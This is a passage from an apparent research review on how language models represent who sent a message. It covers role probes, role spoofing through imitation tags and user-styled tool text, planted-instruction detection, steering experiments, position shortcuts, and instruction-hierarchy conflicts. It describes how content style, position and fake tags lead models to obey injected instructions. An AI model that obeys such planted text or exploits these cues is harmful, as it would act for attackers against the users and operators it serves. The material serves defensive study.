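| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Under tool tags, the user score stayed between 76% and 88%, and the tool score never reached 20%. The models' own replies kept assistant scores of 85% to 98%. The pattern was similar from the early layers to the last, and the tag did not dominate the scores at any layer.

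The tag does shift the states in the right direction, though less than the style does. In gpt-oss-120b, the average user score is 23 times the tool score under user tags but 8 times under tool tags. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ratio falls from about 20 to 4.

These results do not necessarily mean that the models mistook the source of the text. A tool result can contain a chat log, and representing which lines a user wrote would help a model interpret it. Since the test put whole conversations inside a tool message, a high user score might mean that the document quotes a user, not that the current user sent it. The probe can't distinguish these possibilities because its training data did not systematically include quoted speakers.

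### Asking models who sent a message

A more direct test is to ask the model. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, merged several consecutive messages from agent conversations into one, so some of the text had the content of one role but the tag of another. They then asked the model whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result, and compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". In a second version, the messages contained random web text, which gives no clue to its sender, and ordinary text that resembled role tags.

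The models made mistakes in both versions, but in different proportions. GPT-5.4 made mistakes more often with misleading content than with imitation tags. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never made mistakes with misleading content but failed when the text contained imitation tags. Some models therefore misattribute messages because of their content, but style isn't the main influence in every model.

A model could avoid both errors with a simple rule: find the most recent special token and use the role word after it. This rule is reliable because a tag's special tokens can enter the sequence only through the chat template. The software converts any typed imitation into ordinary text tokens. Edelman and colleagues point out that even a two-layer transformer can implement this rule. But training may not favor it, since relying on content or on anything that looks like a tag gives the same answer in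 almost all training data.

They tested this explanation by training a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations. Each role's tokens came from a separate distribution, so content and tags both revealed the speaker. To imitate ordinary pretraining, they left separators out of 90% of the early conversations and used ordinary tokens as labels in the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on properly tagged conversations. It handled normal conversations almost perfectly, but when a tool message had user-like content, it responded as if a user had written the message. It attended mostly to nearby content tokens.

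Further training on such conflicts corrected this mistake and taught the model to attend to structure, but it also led the model to treat ordinary tokens that resembled a tag as a real tag.

Transfer was similarly poor in a large model, Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning it to resist imitation tags did not help it resist misleading content. Fine-tuning it to resist misleading content raised its accuracy on a few kinds of imitation tags, but only to 36.2%.

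### Whether the role score causes behaviour

Ye and colleagues also found that role scores, measured before the model starts to respond, predict how often it obeys instructions planted in the text. They concluded that models obey these instructions because they represent the text as coming from the wrong source. But style could affect the score and the behaviour separately, in which case changing the internal role would not change what the model does.

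Mogford, a professional security tester, compared the role score to a lever if it affects the model's behavior and a thermometer if it only reflects it. After reproducing the main effects on gpt-oss-20b, Mogford tried to change the score while keeping the text fixed. The experiment used 16 prompts, each in a styled version that resembled the model's reasoning and a plain version with the same content. The model complied with 75% of the styled prompts and 25% of the plain ones.

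Mogford tested whether the probe's reasoning direction affects compliance, but the steering method was too weak to tell. Steering the plain prompts along this direction until their reasoning score was about 0.93 left compliance at 25%. That might suggest the direction has no effect, but a second direction that should have changed compliance if anything could also did little. Mogford built it from the difference between prompts the model had complied with and prompts it had refused. Steering towards compliance moved the plain prompts from 25% to 19%, a difference of one prompt, and steering towards refusal moved the styled prompts from 75% to 62%, a difference of two.

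In an activation patching experiment, Mogford replaced the states of the styled text with those of the plain text, and compliance fell from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. Patching only the role directions, amplified to a similar size, had no clearer effect than patching random directions. Any large disturbance seems to make the model refuse, so these results don't show that the role directions have a specific effect. With 16 prompts, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

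Two other observations made Mogford lean towards the thermometer explanation. About 95% of the difference between the styled and plain states lay outside the probe's role directions, and within a single style the score no longer predicted compliance. Neither is strong evidence. A paraphrase changes word choice, rhythm and length, so most of the difference would lie outside the role directions even if the remaining 5% controlled the decision. And if all the styled prompts have high scores, there is little variation from which to predict compliance.

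### The argument from instrumental variables

Replying to Mogford, Ye agreed that the probe's direction measures the role feature but does not control it. Ye's team got some promising steering results at first, but they were not robust. Ye instead based the causal claim on instrumental variables, a method from economics.

The method helps when researchers cannot set a variable $X$ directly. They look for an instrument $Z$ that changes $X$ and affects the outcome $Y$ only through $X$. If $Z$ is either 0 or 1, the estimated effect of $X$ on $Y$ is

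$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[X \mid Z=1] - E[X \mid Z=0]}$$

Here, $X$ is the role the model internally assigns to a planted instruction, $Y$ is whether the model obeys it, and $Z$ is a declaration that the instruction comes from a user or a tool. The instruction stays the same. If a user declaration raised $X$ by 0.4 and obedience by 20 percentage points, the formula would give 0.5, meaning that a full change of role would raise obedience by 50 percentage points.

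Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b with 212 framings. The user score predicted obedience even after they controlled for the role the framing declared. In their regression, a 0.1 increase in the score was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of obedience.

The weak point is the condition that $Z$ affects $Y$ only through $X$. Declaring that a text comes from the user may also make it look like a request, and the model might respond to that regardless of who it represents as the author. Ye argued that any such third factor would have to respond to real tags when the content is fixed, respond to declared roles, and influence obedience, and that anything meeting all three conditions would be role identity or a component of it.

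This answer settles part of the question by definition. A user tag shows who wrote a text and also marks it as something to act on, and a model could represent these separately. The argument makes it likely that something closely tied to the role affects obedience, but it doesn't establish that the probe measures it. Ye also accepted that the experiments on reasoning style are harder to interpret, because a paraphrase changes many things at once.

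### Steering with declared roles

In July 2026, participants in a research cohort tried a different steering vector on gpt-oss-20b. They presented the same planted instruction in two versions, one with a user declaration and one with a tool declaration. They averaged the layer 11 activations at the instruction's tokens for each version, then subtracted the tool average from the user average. Adding this vector to the tool version brought the user score in layer 14 close to 1, and obedience rose from near 0 to nearly 80% as they increased the vector's strength. Subtracting the vector from the user version reduced obedience to almost zero.

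This is better evidence of causal influence than any earlier result, because the text stayed the same and the effect was large in both directions. The intervention may have worked where Mogford's failed because it used a different vector. A probe's weights give the best direction for telling classes apart, but later layers may not use that direction.

The test used 50 runs at each strength, so a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The random comparison vectors had only 20 runs at each strength. All the evidence comes from one model and one kind of planted instruction. The vector also contains everything that differs between the two declarations, including any signal that marks the text as a request, so the result does not answer the objection to Ye's argument.

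*How Language Models Choose Sides*, also from 2026, steers models towards either the system message or the user message when their instructions conflict. In one example, the system message asks for plain English and the user asks for JSON, a data format. The unsteered model returned a simple JSON object, and steering towards the user's side produced a more elaborate one. Strong steering towards the system's side produced a response that passed the automatic check but had a distorted meaning. A steering direction like this can influence which instruction the model follows, but it may not represent who wrote each one.

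### Reading a role and changing a decision

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested reading and control with a different notion of role: whether a model represents text within a user message as an instruction or as data. "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" makes the calculation an instruction, and "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76" makes it data. They used 1,440 such prompts per model, with and without quotation marks around the calculation.

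The researchers measured their probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When they reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training, the probes still reached 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only features such as length, punctuation and position scored 0.508. However, the probe reads the last token before the response, where the model must already prepare either to carry out the request or to summarise it, so the probe may detect the coming task rather than a label on the text.

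For the causal test, Yu and colleagues used 100 pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation. They changed only the part of the state along the role direction $d$, a vector of length one. With $h$ for the original state and $h^D$ for the state from the other request, the patched state is

$$h' = h + \big(d \cdot (h^D - h)\big)\, d$$

Replacing this part in layers 8 to 16 of Qwen-2.5-7B never changed which tool the model chose. Replacing it in layers 18 to 22 changed 82% to 98% of the choices, while replacing everything else changed only 4% to 7%.

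The result is hard to interpret as an effect of role. Both requests in a pair are user instructions, so if the direction represented only role, there would be almost no difference to transfer. In the late layers, the direction must also carry information about which tool to use, so Yu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of sensitivity to the direction, not of role alone.

In longer agent tasks, the role direction separated runs in which the model obeyed a planted instruction from runs in which it resisted, with an AUROC of 0.835 in layer 24. But editing the states along this direction had little effect on obedience, which stayed near the usual 34.6% in 240 new runs. Editing along a direction computed from obeyed and resisted runs in the same environment lowered it to 21.2%. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with obedience at 32.5% normally, 31.6% after edits along the role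 direction, and 19.5% after edits along the direction fitted to the environment.

On simpler artificial tasks, the role direction did reduce obedience in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 46% to 26%. Another direction, estimated from instructions and data in artificial tool results, reduced obedience from 85.2% to 15.4% in that setting but had almost no effect on instructions from a workplace chat or from stored memory. This suggests that a model may have several role-related directions, each of which affects behaviour only in some contexts. If so, the July vector could work even though the general direction of Yu and colleagues did not.

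### Role probes as detectors

A role probe doesn't have to be a lever to be a useful warning signal. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested one on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each model received 2,000 documents with planted instructions and 1,000 harmless documents. Qwen obeyed 800 of the instructions and Gemma 569. The detector was the document's average system score, since a planted instruction might gain influence if the model represents it as privileged text. The AUROCs were:

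| Comparison | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed instructions against harmless documents | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Ignored instructions against harmless documents | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| All planted instructions against harmless documents | 0.707 | 0.770 |

Each figure compares a group of planted instructions with the same 1,000 harmless documents. On Qwen, a random document whose instruction the model obeyed has a higher system score than a random harmless one 82% of the time. The gap between the first two rows suggests that obeyed instructions tend to score higher than ignored ones, though none of the figures compares the two directly. The last row is the average of the first two, weighted by group size, so it depends on how many instructions the model obeyed.

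Gupta and Tembey put all the documents, including the harmless ones, in the same template, which had a fixed system message and a user message with one field for the task and another for the document. If the harmless documents had come as plain messages, the detector could have scored well just by responding to the template. The documents would also have started at different positions, which matters because system scores fall with position. With matched templates, neither difference can explain the result.

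The result tests the original method only indirectly, as that method applies the user score to text in tool results. The obeyed and ignored instructions may also differ in wording, because Gupta and Tembey replaced 53 failed instructions for Qwen and 234 for Gemma with reworked versions that succeeded.

An attention-based detector measures how far selected heads shift attention from the user's task to the document just before the response. It separated planted instructions from harmless documents better when the model obeyed them than when it ignored them, with AUROCs for obeyed instructions of 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma. A probe trained to detect planted instructions did better on ignored ones, with AUROCs on Qwen of 0.898 for ignored instructions and 0.637 for obeyed ones. Instructions that a model easily recognises as planted may also be easier for it to ignore.

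Edelman and colleagues got much better results by training role probes on conversations of several messages filled with random tokens, where Ye and colleagues had used single messages. Random tokens can't reveal the role, so the probe has to distinguish the current message's tag from earlier ones. The software has a record of each message's true role, so it can raise an alarm when the probe assigns part of a tool result to the user.

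These probes almost perfectly distinguished clean conversations from those where part of a tool result imitated a user. At false alarm rates of up to 1%, they beat the best of more than 100 versions of Ye and colleagues' method, as well as probes trained directly on examples of planted instructions. The test counted only planted instructions that the model had acted on at least once in eight runs. It also covered only text that imitates another role, and Edelman and colleagues say their probes can't detect planted instructions without such imitation.

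## Position as a stand-in for role

Because the system message usually comes first, position can replace the role tag in the same way as writing style.

### Fine-tuning a model to separate system and user text

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked what a model learns when developers train it to rank system instructions above user text. They first tested a version of GPT-3.5 trained this way. Each system message set a restriction, such as giving no specific investment advice, and each user message requested something it ruled out. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to drop the restriction. A model that tracks roles should ignore this sentence in a user message and obey it in a system message.

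The original GPT-3.5 refused every request when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. After the training, it refused 99.8% and 99.2%, respectively. It had apparently learned to reject the sentence wherever it appeared, which made it less sensitive to roles than before.

For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained only on harmless text, so that the model couldn't succeed by memorising suspicious phrases. They used about 2,300 examples built from 50 system instructions. In one example, the system message instructs the model to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message reads "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical", because the user's text is data for the task, not a question to answer. They fine-tuned only the query and key matrices of Llama-3-8B-Instruct,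 which determine where heads attend.

The test used a different kind of task. The system message told the model to check for a password, and the user messages, many of them from two online games called Gandalf and TensorTrust, tried to get around the check or reveal the system message. The table shows the percentage of correct responses:

| Stage of training | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust Extraction | TensorTrust Hijacking |
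|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| After fine-tuning | 90 | 86 | 33 | 33 |
| With swapped examples added | 94 | 94 | 96 | 72 |

### Two shortcuts

The errors that remained despite the apparent progress in the second row had a pattern. The fine-tuned model obeyed a user message that asked for a grammar check, a kind of task that had appeared in system messages during training. To test whether the model was judging text by its type of task, Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation data. The swap reversed which text was the instruction and which was data, so the replies should have changed, but they stayed largely the same. The last row shows the results after the researchers added swapped examples to the training data, so that the type of task no longer indicated the role.

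The improved model also began to follow the user's text when general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before the password instruction. Developers often begin a system message with such remarks. They did much less harm when they came after the instruction. On a simplified version of the test, the first insertion before the instruction lowered accuracy from 100% to below 50%.

The added remarks change both the meaning of the prompt and the instruction's distance from the start. To isolate the effect of distance, Wang and colleagues inserted blank filler in one test and raised the instruction's position numbers in another. In both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the instruction as privileged. The second test is more convincing because it left the tokens unchanged. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model gave special weight to whatever came first and treated everything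 after it, including the password instruction and the user's message, as equally important.

They suspect the model learned this easily because pretraining had already given it strong ways of marking the first tokens, such as attention sinks, while role tags are rare in pretraining text. They did not test this explanation. The shortcuts also come from fine-tuning on a small set of single exchanges, and a model trained on much more varied conversations might not have them.

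### A gap in the position numbers

One could add training examples for each shortcut as it comes to light, and examples with remarks before the instruction did reduce the second one. But Wang and colleagues expected new shortcuts to keep appearing, so they looked for a stronger signal of the role itself. Their method leaves a gap in the position numbers between the two messages. If the last system token is at position $k$, the first token of the user's turn moves from $k+1$ to

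$$k + 1 + d$$

With $d = 512$, if a system message ends at position 8, the user's turn begins at position 521. Under RoPE, every offset between a system token and a user token grows by 512, while offsets within each message stay the same. The shift affects every token of the user's message, whereas a role tag is only a few tokens at its start.

With the first training set, the gap raised Llama's score on TensorTrust Extraction from 33% to 62%, on Gandalf Ignore from 86% to 94% and on TensorTrust Hijacking from 33% to 37%. Its score on Gandalf Summarization fell from 90% to 85%. Gemma-2-9b-it improved from 70% to 92% on extraction and from 37% to 50% on hijacking, and already scored at least 99% on both Gandalf tests. Fine-tuning the role-tag embeddings instead changed no score by more than five points in either model.

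With the swapped examples included, position gaps of 256 and 512 also made both models less sensitive to remarks before the instruction. The unusual position numbers only slightly reduced Llama's accuracy on harmless password attempts, which was 96% to 97% with a gap and 98% without one.

The model still relies on position under this method, but position becomes a more reliable guide because the software can place the gap exactly where one role ends and the next begins. The experiments had only one such boundary. A conversation with several user turns and tool results would need a rule for many gaps, and the later messages would have very high position numbers.

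### System scores in gpt-oss-20b

A model with full commercial training also links early positions to the system role. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed all the tags and shuffled the turns. They then inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message at token 100, with its correct tags, and applied the role probes they had trained on identical web text placed under different role tags.

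The untagged text at the start had system scores close to 100%, and scores fell almost steadily with position. The actual system message scored only about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. When the system message came first, scores also declined quickly. Ye and colleagues conclude that position and tags affect the same internal signal and that position affects it more.

The probe couldn't have learned to link position with role from its training data, which matched positions across the roles. Position also can't be all that the probe detects, since the probe had to identify system tags on new web passages of the same kind, where position gives no clue. However, each training passage had only one role, which may have made the probe less sensitive to a system tag in the middle of a conversation.

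The gpt-oss models use the system message differently from most models. It holds fixed details such as the model's identity and the date, while the developer's instructions go in a separate developer message. During training, the system message would rarely have appeared anywhere but at the start, so this role may be unusually dependent on position.

### Separating order, role and label

An agent may receive conflicting instructions from its operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note saved in an earlier session. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, point out that the source of an instruction usually determines three things at once: the position of the text, the role of the message and a written label such as "Operator policy for this deployment". Their behavioural tests keep the instruction's wording fixed and vary how it reaches the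 model.

The study uses 1,080 scenarios written with the help of AI agents. In one, the task is to produce the data for a web page, and up to five sources each give a different style for the field names, such as camelCase or snake_case. A reply can follow only one of them, and a program checks which. Other scenarios concern which tool to call first, where to save a file, the order of three steps, or whether to refuse an action. The study covers 14 open models with up to 122 billion parameters and nearly 1.9 million replies. The Qwen models ran with and without reasoning, which brings the total to 26 configurations.

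To measure the effect of order, Laddha and colleagues set an instruction from the user against one from a saved note. They put both inside the message that contained the task, or each in a message of its own, and tried both orders. In another experiment, the operator's instruction in the system message always came before the competing one. For gpt-oss they used the developer message. The table gives the lowest and highest result in each family, as a share of the replies that followed one of the two instructions:

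| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First instruction wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator's instruction wins against a later one | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

In the first row, the earlier of two instructions dominates, which resembles the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found. But its advantage shrinks by 20 to 61 percentage points when the instructions are in separate messages, and in most Qwen configurations the later one then dominates. Coming first therefore does not generally give an instruction priority in these models.

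On Qwen 3, the later instruction's success rate also falls by 17 to 29 points when both instructions come before the task. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model may treat an instruction as a correction when it comes after the task.

Their test of the role sends the operator's instruction first, either in the real system message or as a user message with the same label. This is the change in the operator's success rate, in percentage points, when the text moves from the user message to the system message:

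| Type of task | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool or a file location | −49 to −6 | −30 to −9 | −14 to −11 |
| Ordering steps or refusing an action | −29 to 0 | −27 to 0 | +19 to +26 |
| Output format | −4 to +3 | −4 to +13 | +11 to +14 |

In the first row, putting the operator's instruction in the system message made it weaker in all 26 configurations. This may be because chat templates put tool descriptions in the system or developer turn, so an instruction placed there sits next to them, while the labelled version comes after them. The format tasks, which offer no tools to choose from, show no such drop. But this can't be the whole explanation for gpt-oss, because the developer message helped on ordering and refusal tasks, which also involve tools.

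Both versions include the label, so the comparison shows what the role adds to the label, but not what the label does by itself. A separate experiment shows that written marks can strongly affect which instruction a model follows. Each instruction carried a priority number, and the system message gave precedence to lower numbers. The two gpt-oss models obeyed this rule in 92% and 94% of the replies that followed either instruction. Qwen models ranged from 51%, which is about chance, to 98.5%. Reasoning helped most of the Qwen models, raising Qwen3.5-122B from 76% to 95%.

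Laddha and colleagues also tested how well order alone predicts the outcome of conflicts among three or five instructions, using a forecast fitted to conflicts between two. On their scale, a uniform guess scores 0%, and a forecast that uses the observed frequency of each outcome, given the sources and their order, scores 100%. Order alone scored 50% to 62% on Qwen 3 but only 1% to 27% on gpt-oss. Position therefore explains much of what can be predicted in Qwen 3, while gpt-oss depends more on other things, including the source.

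gpt-oss follows the operator less reliably in more realistic prompts. When the researchers placed each instruction inside ordinary text, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words, the developer message's success rate fell from 76% to 46% in gpt-oss-20b and from 85% to 70% in gpt-oss-120b. The developer's instruction no longer came first in its message, which recalls the earlier finding about introductory remarks, but the competing instructions were also placed inside longer texts.

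The percentages also leave out replies that followed neither instruction, and gpt-oss often asked a question instead of acting. With those replies included, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's instruction 51% of the time when it came first, and gpt-oss-20b did so 35% of the time. Most instructions were single lines. The three model families differ in their training and templates, so the study can't show what caused the differences between them.

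### Whether models perceive the role

A model that follows the wrong instruction may have misidentified the role of a message, or it may have represented the role correctly and disregarded it. Ye and colleagues favour the first explanation. They gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system and user messages conflicted, and measured the ratio of system score to user score before it replied. This ratio predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens and 0.60 for the average size of the activations. They argue that swapping system and user tags often changes nothing because the model does not detect the swap.

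A score of 0.74 leaves many outcomes unexplained, and one result from Laddha and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a model that ignores late tags. When the operator's instruction came after the competing one, gpt-oss-20b followed it 88% of the time in a developer message and 63% of the time in a labelled user message. The wording and order were the same, so the developer role must have affected the model's behavior even at a late position. The model also followed the developer message 20 percentage points more often when it came last than when it came first.

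Another way to separate the two explanations is to read the model's written reasoning. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) sorts failures by the first step that goes wrong. The reasoning may omit or misstate a relevant instruction, it may name the instructions but choose the wrong one, or it may choose the right one but the response may not follow it.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applied these categories to prompts whose system and user messages set different tasks. Six models exactly completed the system's task in 10% to 55% of cases. The last category was the largest for eight of the nine models whose failures the paper analysed, accounting for 81% of failures in Qwen3.5-9B and 97.5% in Qwen3.6-27B. The exception was Gemma4-12B-it, where 54% of failures came from not identifying the instructions properly.

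By this measure, most of these models worked out which message should take priority and then did something else. But a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produces its answer. Some failures may also have been imperfect attempts at the right task, since only a complete match counted as success. Both explanations can be true, because a model may give the correct ranking in its reasoning while the internal states that guide its next words still respond to position and style.

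### Three patterns in eight models

*How Language Models Choose Sides* compares conflicts between instructions in different roles with the same conflicts inside one message. It uses 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "answer in JSON" and "answer in plain English", and assigns each instruction to each role in turn. All eight models followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict, so the instructions were not too difficult.

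The measure of authority, $A$, is the share of responses that follow the system message when the two roles conflict, minus the share that follow the first instruction when a single user message contains both:

$$A = P(\text{system wins}) - P(\text{first wins in one message})$$

If a model follows the system message 60% of the time but would have followed the same instruction 40% of the time as the first line of a user message, $A$ is +0.20. The models fell into three groups:

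| Pattern | Models and values of $A$ |
|---|---|
| System message adds authority | Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20), Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19) |
| Little or no effect | Gemma-3-27B (+0.02), Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03) |
| System message loses authority | Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), two Llama models (−0.26 and −0.29) |

Gemma-3-27B has a simple explanation. Its template has no system role and puts the system text into the user's turn.

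The comparison also changes the number of messages, so the negative values do not prove that the Llama models recognise the system role and prefer the user. Laddha and colleagues found that splitting two instructions into separate messages weakens the first one even when neither is in the system message. That effect could produce a negative $A$ in a model that ignores roles, and it would make the positive values underestimates.

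### Reading and steering the outcome

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, but a linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 0.97. A simpler classifier, given only which instructions were in conflict, which role had which, and how forcefully each was worded, reached 0.80, which is a more useful baseline than chance (0.5). For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached 0.95 and the simpler classifier 0.75; for gpt-oss-20b, they reached 0.93 and 0.77.

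*How Language Models Choose Sides* acknowledges that a high score is expected at this point, because the state must already reflect the coming response. The signal also varied with the subject of the conflict. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of instruction averaged 0.50 on the other categories, no better than chance.

The steering experiment used four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". The researchers trained one probe for each conflict in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged the four probe directions and added the result to the activations while the model wrote. Among coherent responses, the share that followed the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%.

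No single direction did as well. At a somewhat lower strength, compliance reached 0.395 with the average direction and between 0.11 and 0.26 with the four separate ones. The direction that best separated the two outcomes was poor at changing the outcome. It raised compliance only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition.

Each of the four conflicts was tested with both assignments of roles, and six of the eight cases rose above 0.65. For the lists and the opening word, steering favoured the system message whichever instruction it contained, as a direction for the system's side should. For JSON, steering worked only when the system message asked for plain English, not JSON, and tense also responded in only one assignment. In those two conflicts, the vector may have favoured one kind of output rather than one role.

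In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) compared conflicts between the system and user roles with conflicts between social cues in the same model. For the social conflicts, a single user message attributed two conflicting instructions to a chief executive and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority. Probes for the outcome worked well in every case. The probe directions for the three social conflicts were similar to one another but nearly perpendicular to the direction for the system-user conflict, so the model does not seem to use one general representation of authority.

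Zeng then measured how much attention to each instruction's tokens raised or lowered the score of the response's first word. The two instructions pushed the score in opposite directions in 26% of the conflicts between system and user and in 16% of those between a majority and a minority. Among these opposed cases, the system's instruction supported the chosen word in only 11% of the system-user conflicts, while the majority's did in 72% of the majority-minority conflicts. Zeng interprets this as the model detecting the conflict but seldom resolving it in favour of the system. The measure shows only that the two instructions had opposing effects on one word.

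The model readily obeyed social authority, so Zeng tried to transfer that obedience to the system message. The method was to add a steering vector, calculated as the difference between the average activations for majority conflicts and for system conflicts. The test question was the capital of China, with fewer than five words required in one role's message and more than 30 in the other's. Stronger steering shortened the answers in both arrangements, even when the system message required a long answer. Zeng describes the effect as stronger instruction following regardless of role, but a vector that simply shortens answers would have had the same effect. In one arrangement, a random vector of equal magnitude also shortened them.

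The causal evidence on conflicts between system and user messages is narrow. It comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, and covers four conflicts in one study and a single question about length in the other. The wider set of 41 conflicts mostly involves rules about format, wording and style, which a program can check. Neither study steered the model on conflicts over actions such as revealing private data or deleting a file. Those conflicts may depend on other representations, such as the ones behind refusals.

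## How models represent their own turns and other speakers' turns

System and user messages reach a model from outside, but the model has to continue the assistant's turn and later treat it as its own. A model could track which turns are its own with a fixed mark on every assistant message. It could also use a relative code, like the words "I" and "you", whose referents depend on who is speaking. Experiments have found evidence of both methods.

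### Emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker

The evidence for a relative code comes from a study of emotions at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents 171 emotions, such as calm, pride and desperation. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a random emotion, so that the person might be excited while the assistant was melancholy. They then looked for each emotion's direction in Claude's activations, separately for each combination of speaker and turn:

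| | On the human's turn | On the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The directions with the same label in the table were alike. For example, the direction for an angry human on the human's turn closely resembled the direction for an angry assistant on the assistant's turn. If Claude had one code for the human's emotions and another for the assistant's, the two directions in each row would have been alike instead. The directions for the present speaker and the other speaker were nearly orthogonal, so Claude can represent both speakers' emotions at the same token with little interference.

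Suppose an angry user writes to a calm assistant. On the user's words, the present-speaker code is "angry" and the other-speaker code is "calm". When the assistant's turn begins, the present-speaker code becomes "calm" and the other-speaker code becomes "angry". The other-speaker directions also seem to partly reflect how the present speaker might react, not only what the other speaker feels.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no significant representation specific to the human or to the assistant, although they can't rule out one that their method missed. When they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they found much the same directions.

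Weight sharing is a plausible explanation, but the study did not test it. The same weights help predict the next word at every position, and the current speaker's emotion is usually the most useful one for that prediction. A single set of directions for the current speaker's emotion can work in every turn, whereas separate sets for users and assistants would require duplicate weights. Pretraining also favours shared directions, because the model learns to predict the words of many speakers, none of whom is the model. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that developers train the model to play the assistant only after pretraining.

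A relative code has to switch when the turn changes. The researchers tested this with eight prompts, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job, where they expected the reply's emotion to differ from the user's. Emotion activations at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with those at the colon after the word "Assistant". Activations at the colon correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. The switch therefore happens by the end of the role tag, before the reply begins.

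Claude does not appear to keep each speaker's emotion active throughout the conversation. The researchers trained a probe to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. The probe chose correctly among 15 emotions in 39% to 83% of held-out dialogues, depending on the dialogue type. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. But when a text referred back to a person, that person's emotion reappeared in the later layers. As in the binding experiments, the model may leave information in the key-value cache and retrieve it when needed.

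A relative code alone doesn't identify which earlier turns were the assistant's. The emotion probes also couldn't have found a fixed marker of the assistant's turns, because each probe compares different emotions at one kind of token, so anything all assistant tokens share cancels out.

### One text in three roles

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a self-index in 25 open-weight chat models from 14 developers. A self-index is a fixed difference in activations that marks a message as belonging to the model's own role. They distinguish it from self-reference, the ability to recognise one's own messages when asked, and they set aside subjective experience.

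Their 150 test messages are neutral descriptions of about 50 to 65 tokens, with no "I" or "you", no role names and no instructions. One describes a ledger page with three numbered entries, grey lines in the margin and a blank back. Each text appears once as an assistant message, once as a user message and once as a system message, always followed by the same user message. In the main test, the text opens the conversation. In another version, which they call natural order, the text is the reply to a request for a short description.

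The researchers gave the same prepared texts to many models, so the message under test need not come from the model being tested. The tests measure whether a model can identify the source that the conversation assigns to a text, not who wrote it. If the conversation assigns a prepared text to the model, "you" is the correct answer even though the model didn't generate the text. Whether models recognise text they did generate is a separate question.

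Li and colleagues compare the self-index to corollary discharge, the signal an animal's brain uses to mark sensations caused by its own actions. A cricket, for instance, suppresses its response to its own chirps. The comparison is loose, because corollary discharge accompanies the action, while the self-index depends on how the software labels a message.

For a message in role $r$, the paper describes the state at one layer and token as

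$$h^{(r)} \approx c + \mathbf{1}[r = A]\,u + \varepsilon^{(r)}$$

Here $c$ is the content, $u$ is the self-index, which is present only if the role is assistant ($A$), and $\varepsilon^{(r)}$ is everything else. If $u$ is the main effect of the role, the user and system versions of a text should lie close together and the assistant version should stand apart. The distance ratio measures this. With $D_{US}$ for the distance between the user and system versions, and $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ for their distances from the assistant version, it is

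$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart, and the assistant version is 7 units from the user version and 9 from the system version. Then $R_A$ is 2/8, or 0.25. The ratio is 9/4.5 = 2 for the user and 7/5.5 ≈ 1.27 for the system. The assistant has the smallest ratio, so it is the odd one out. If all three distances were equal, every ratio would be 1.

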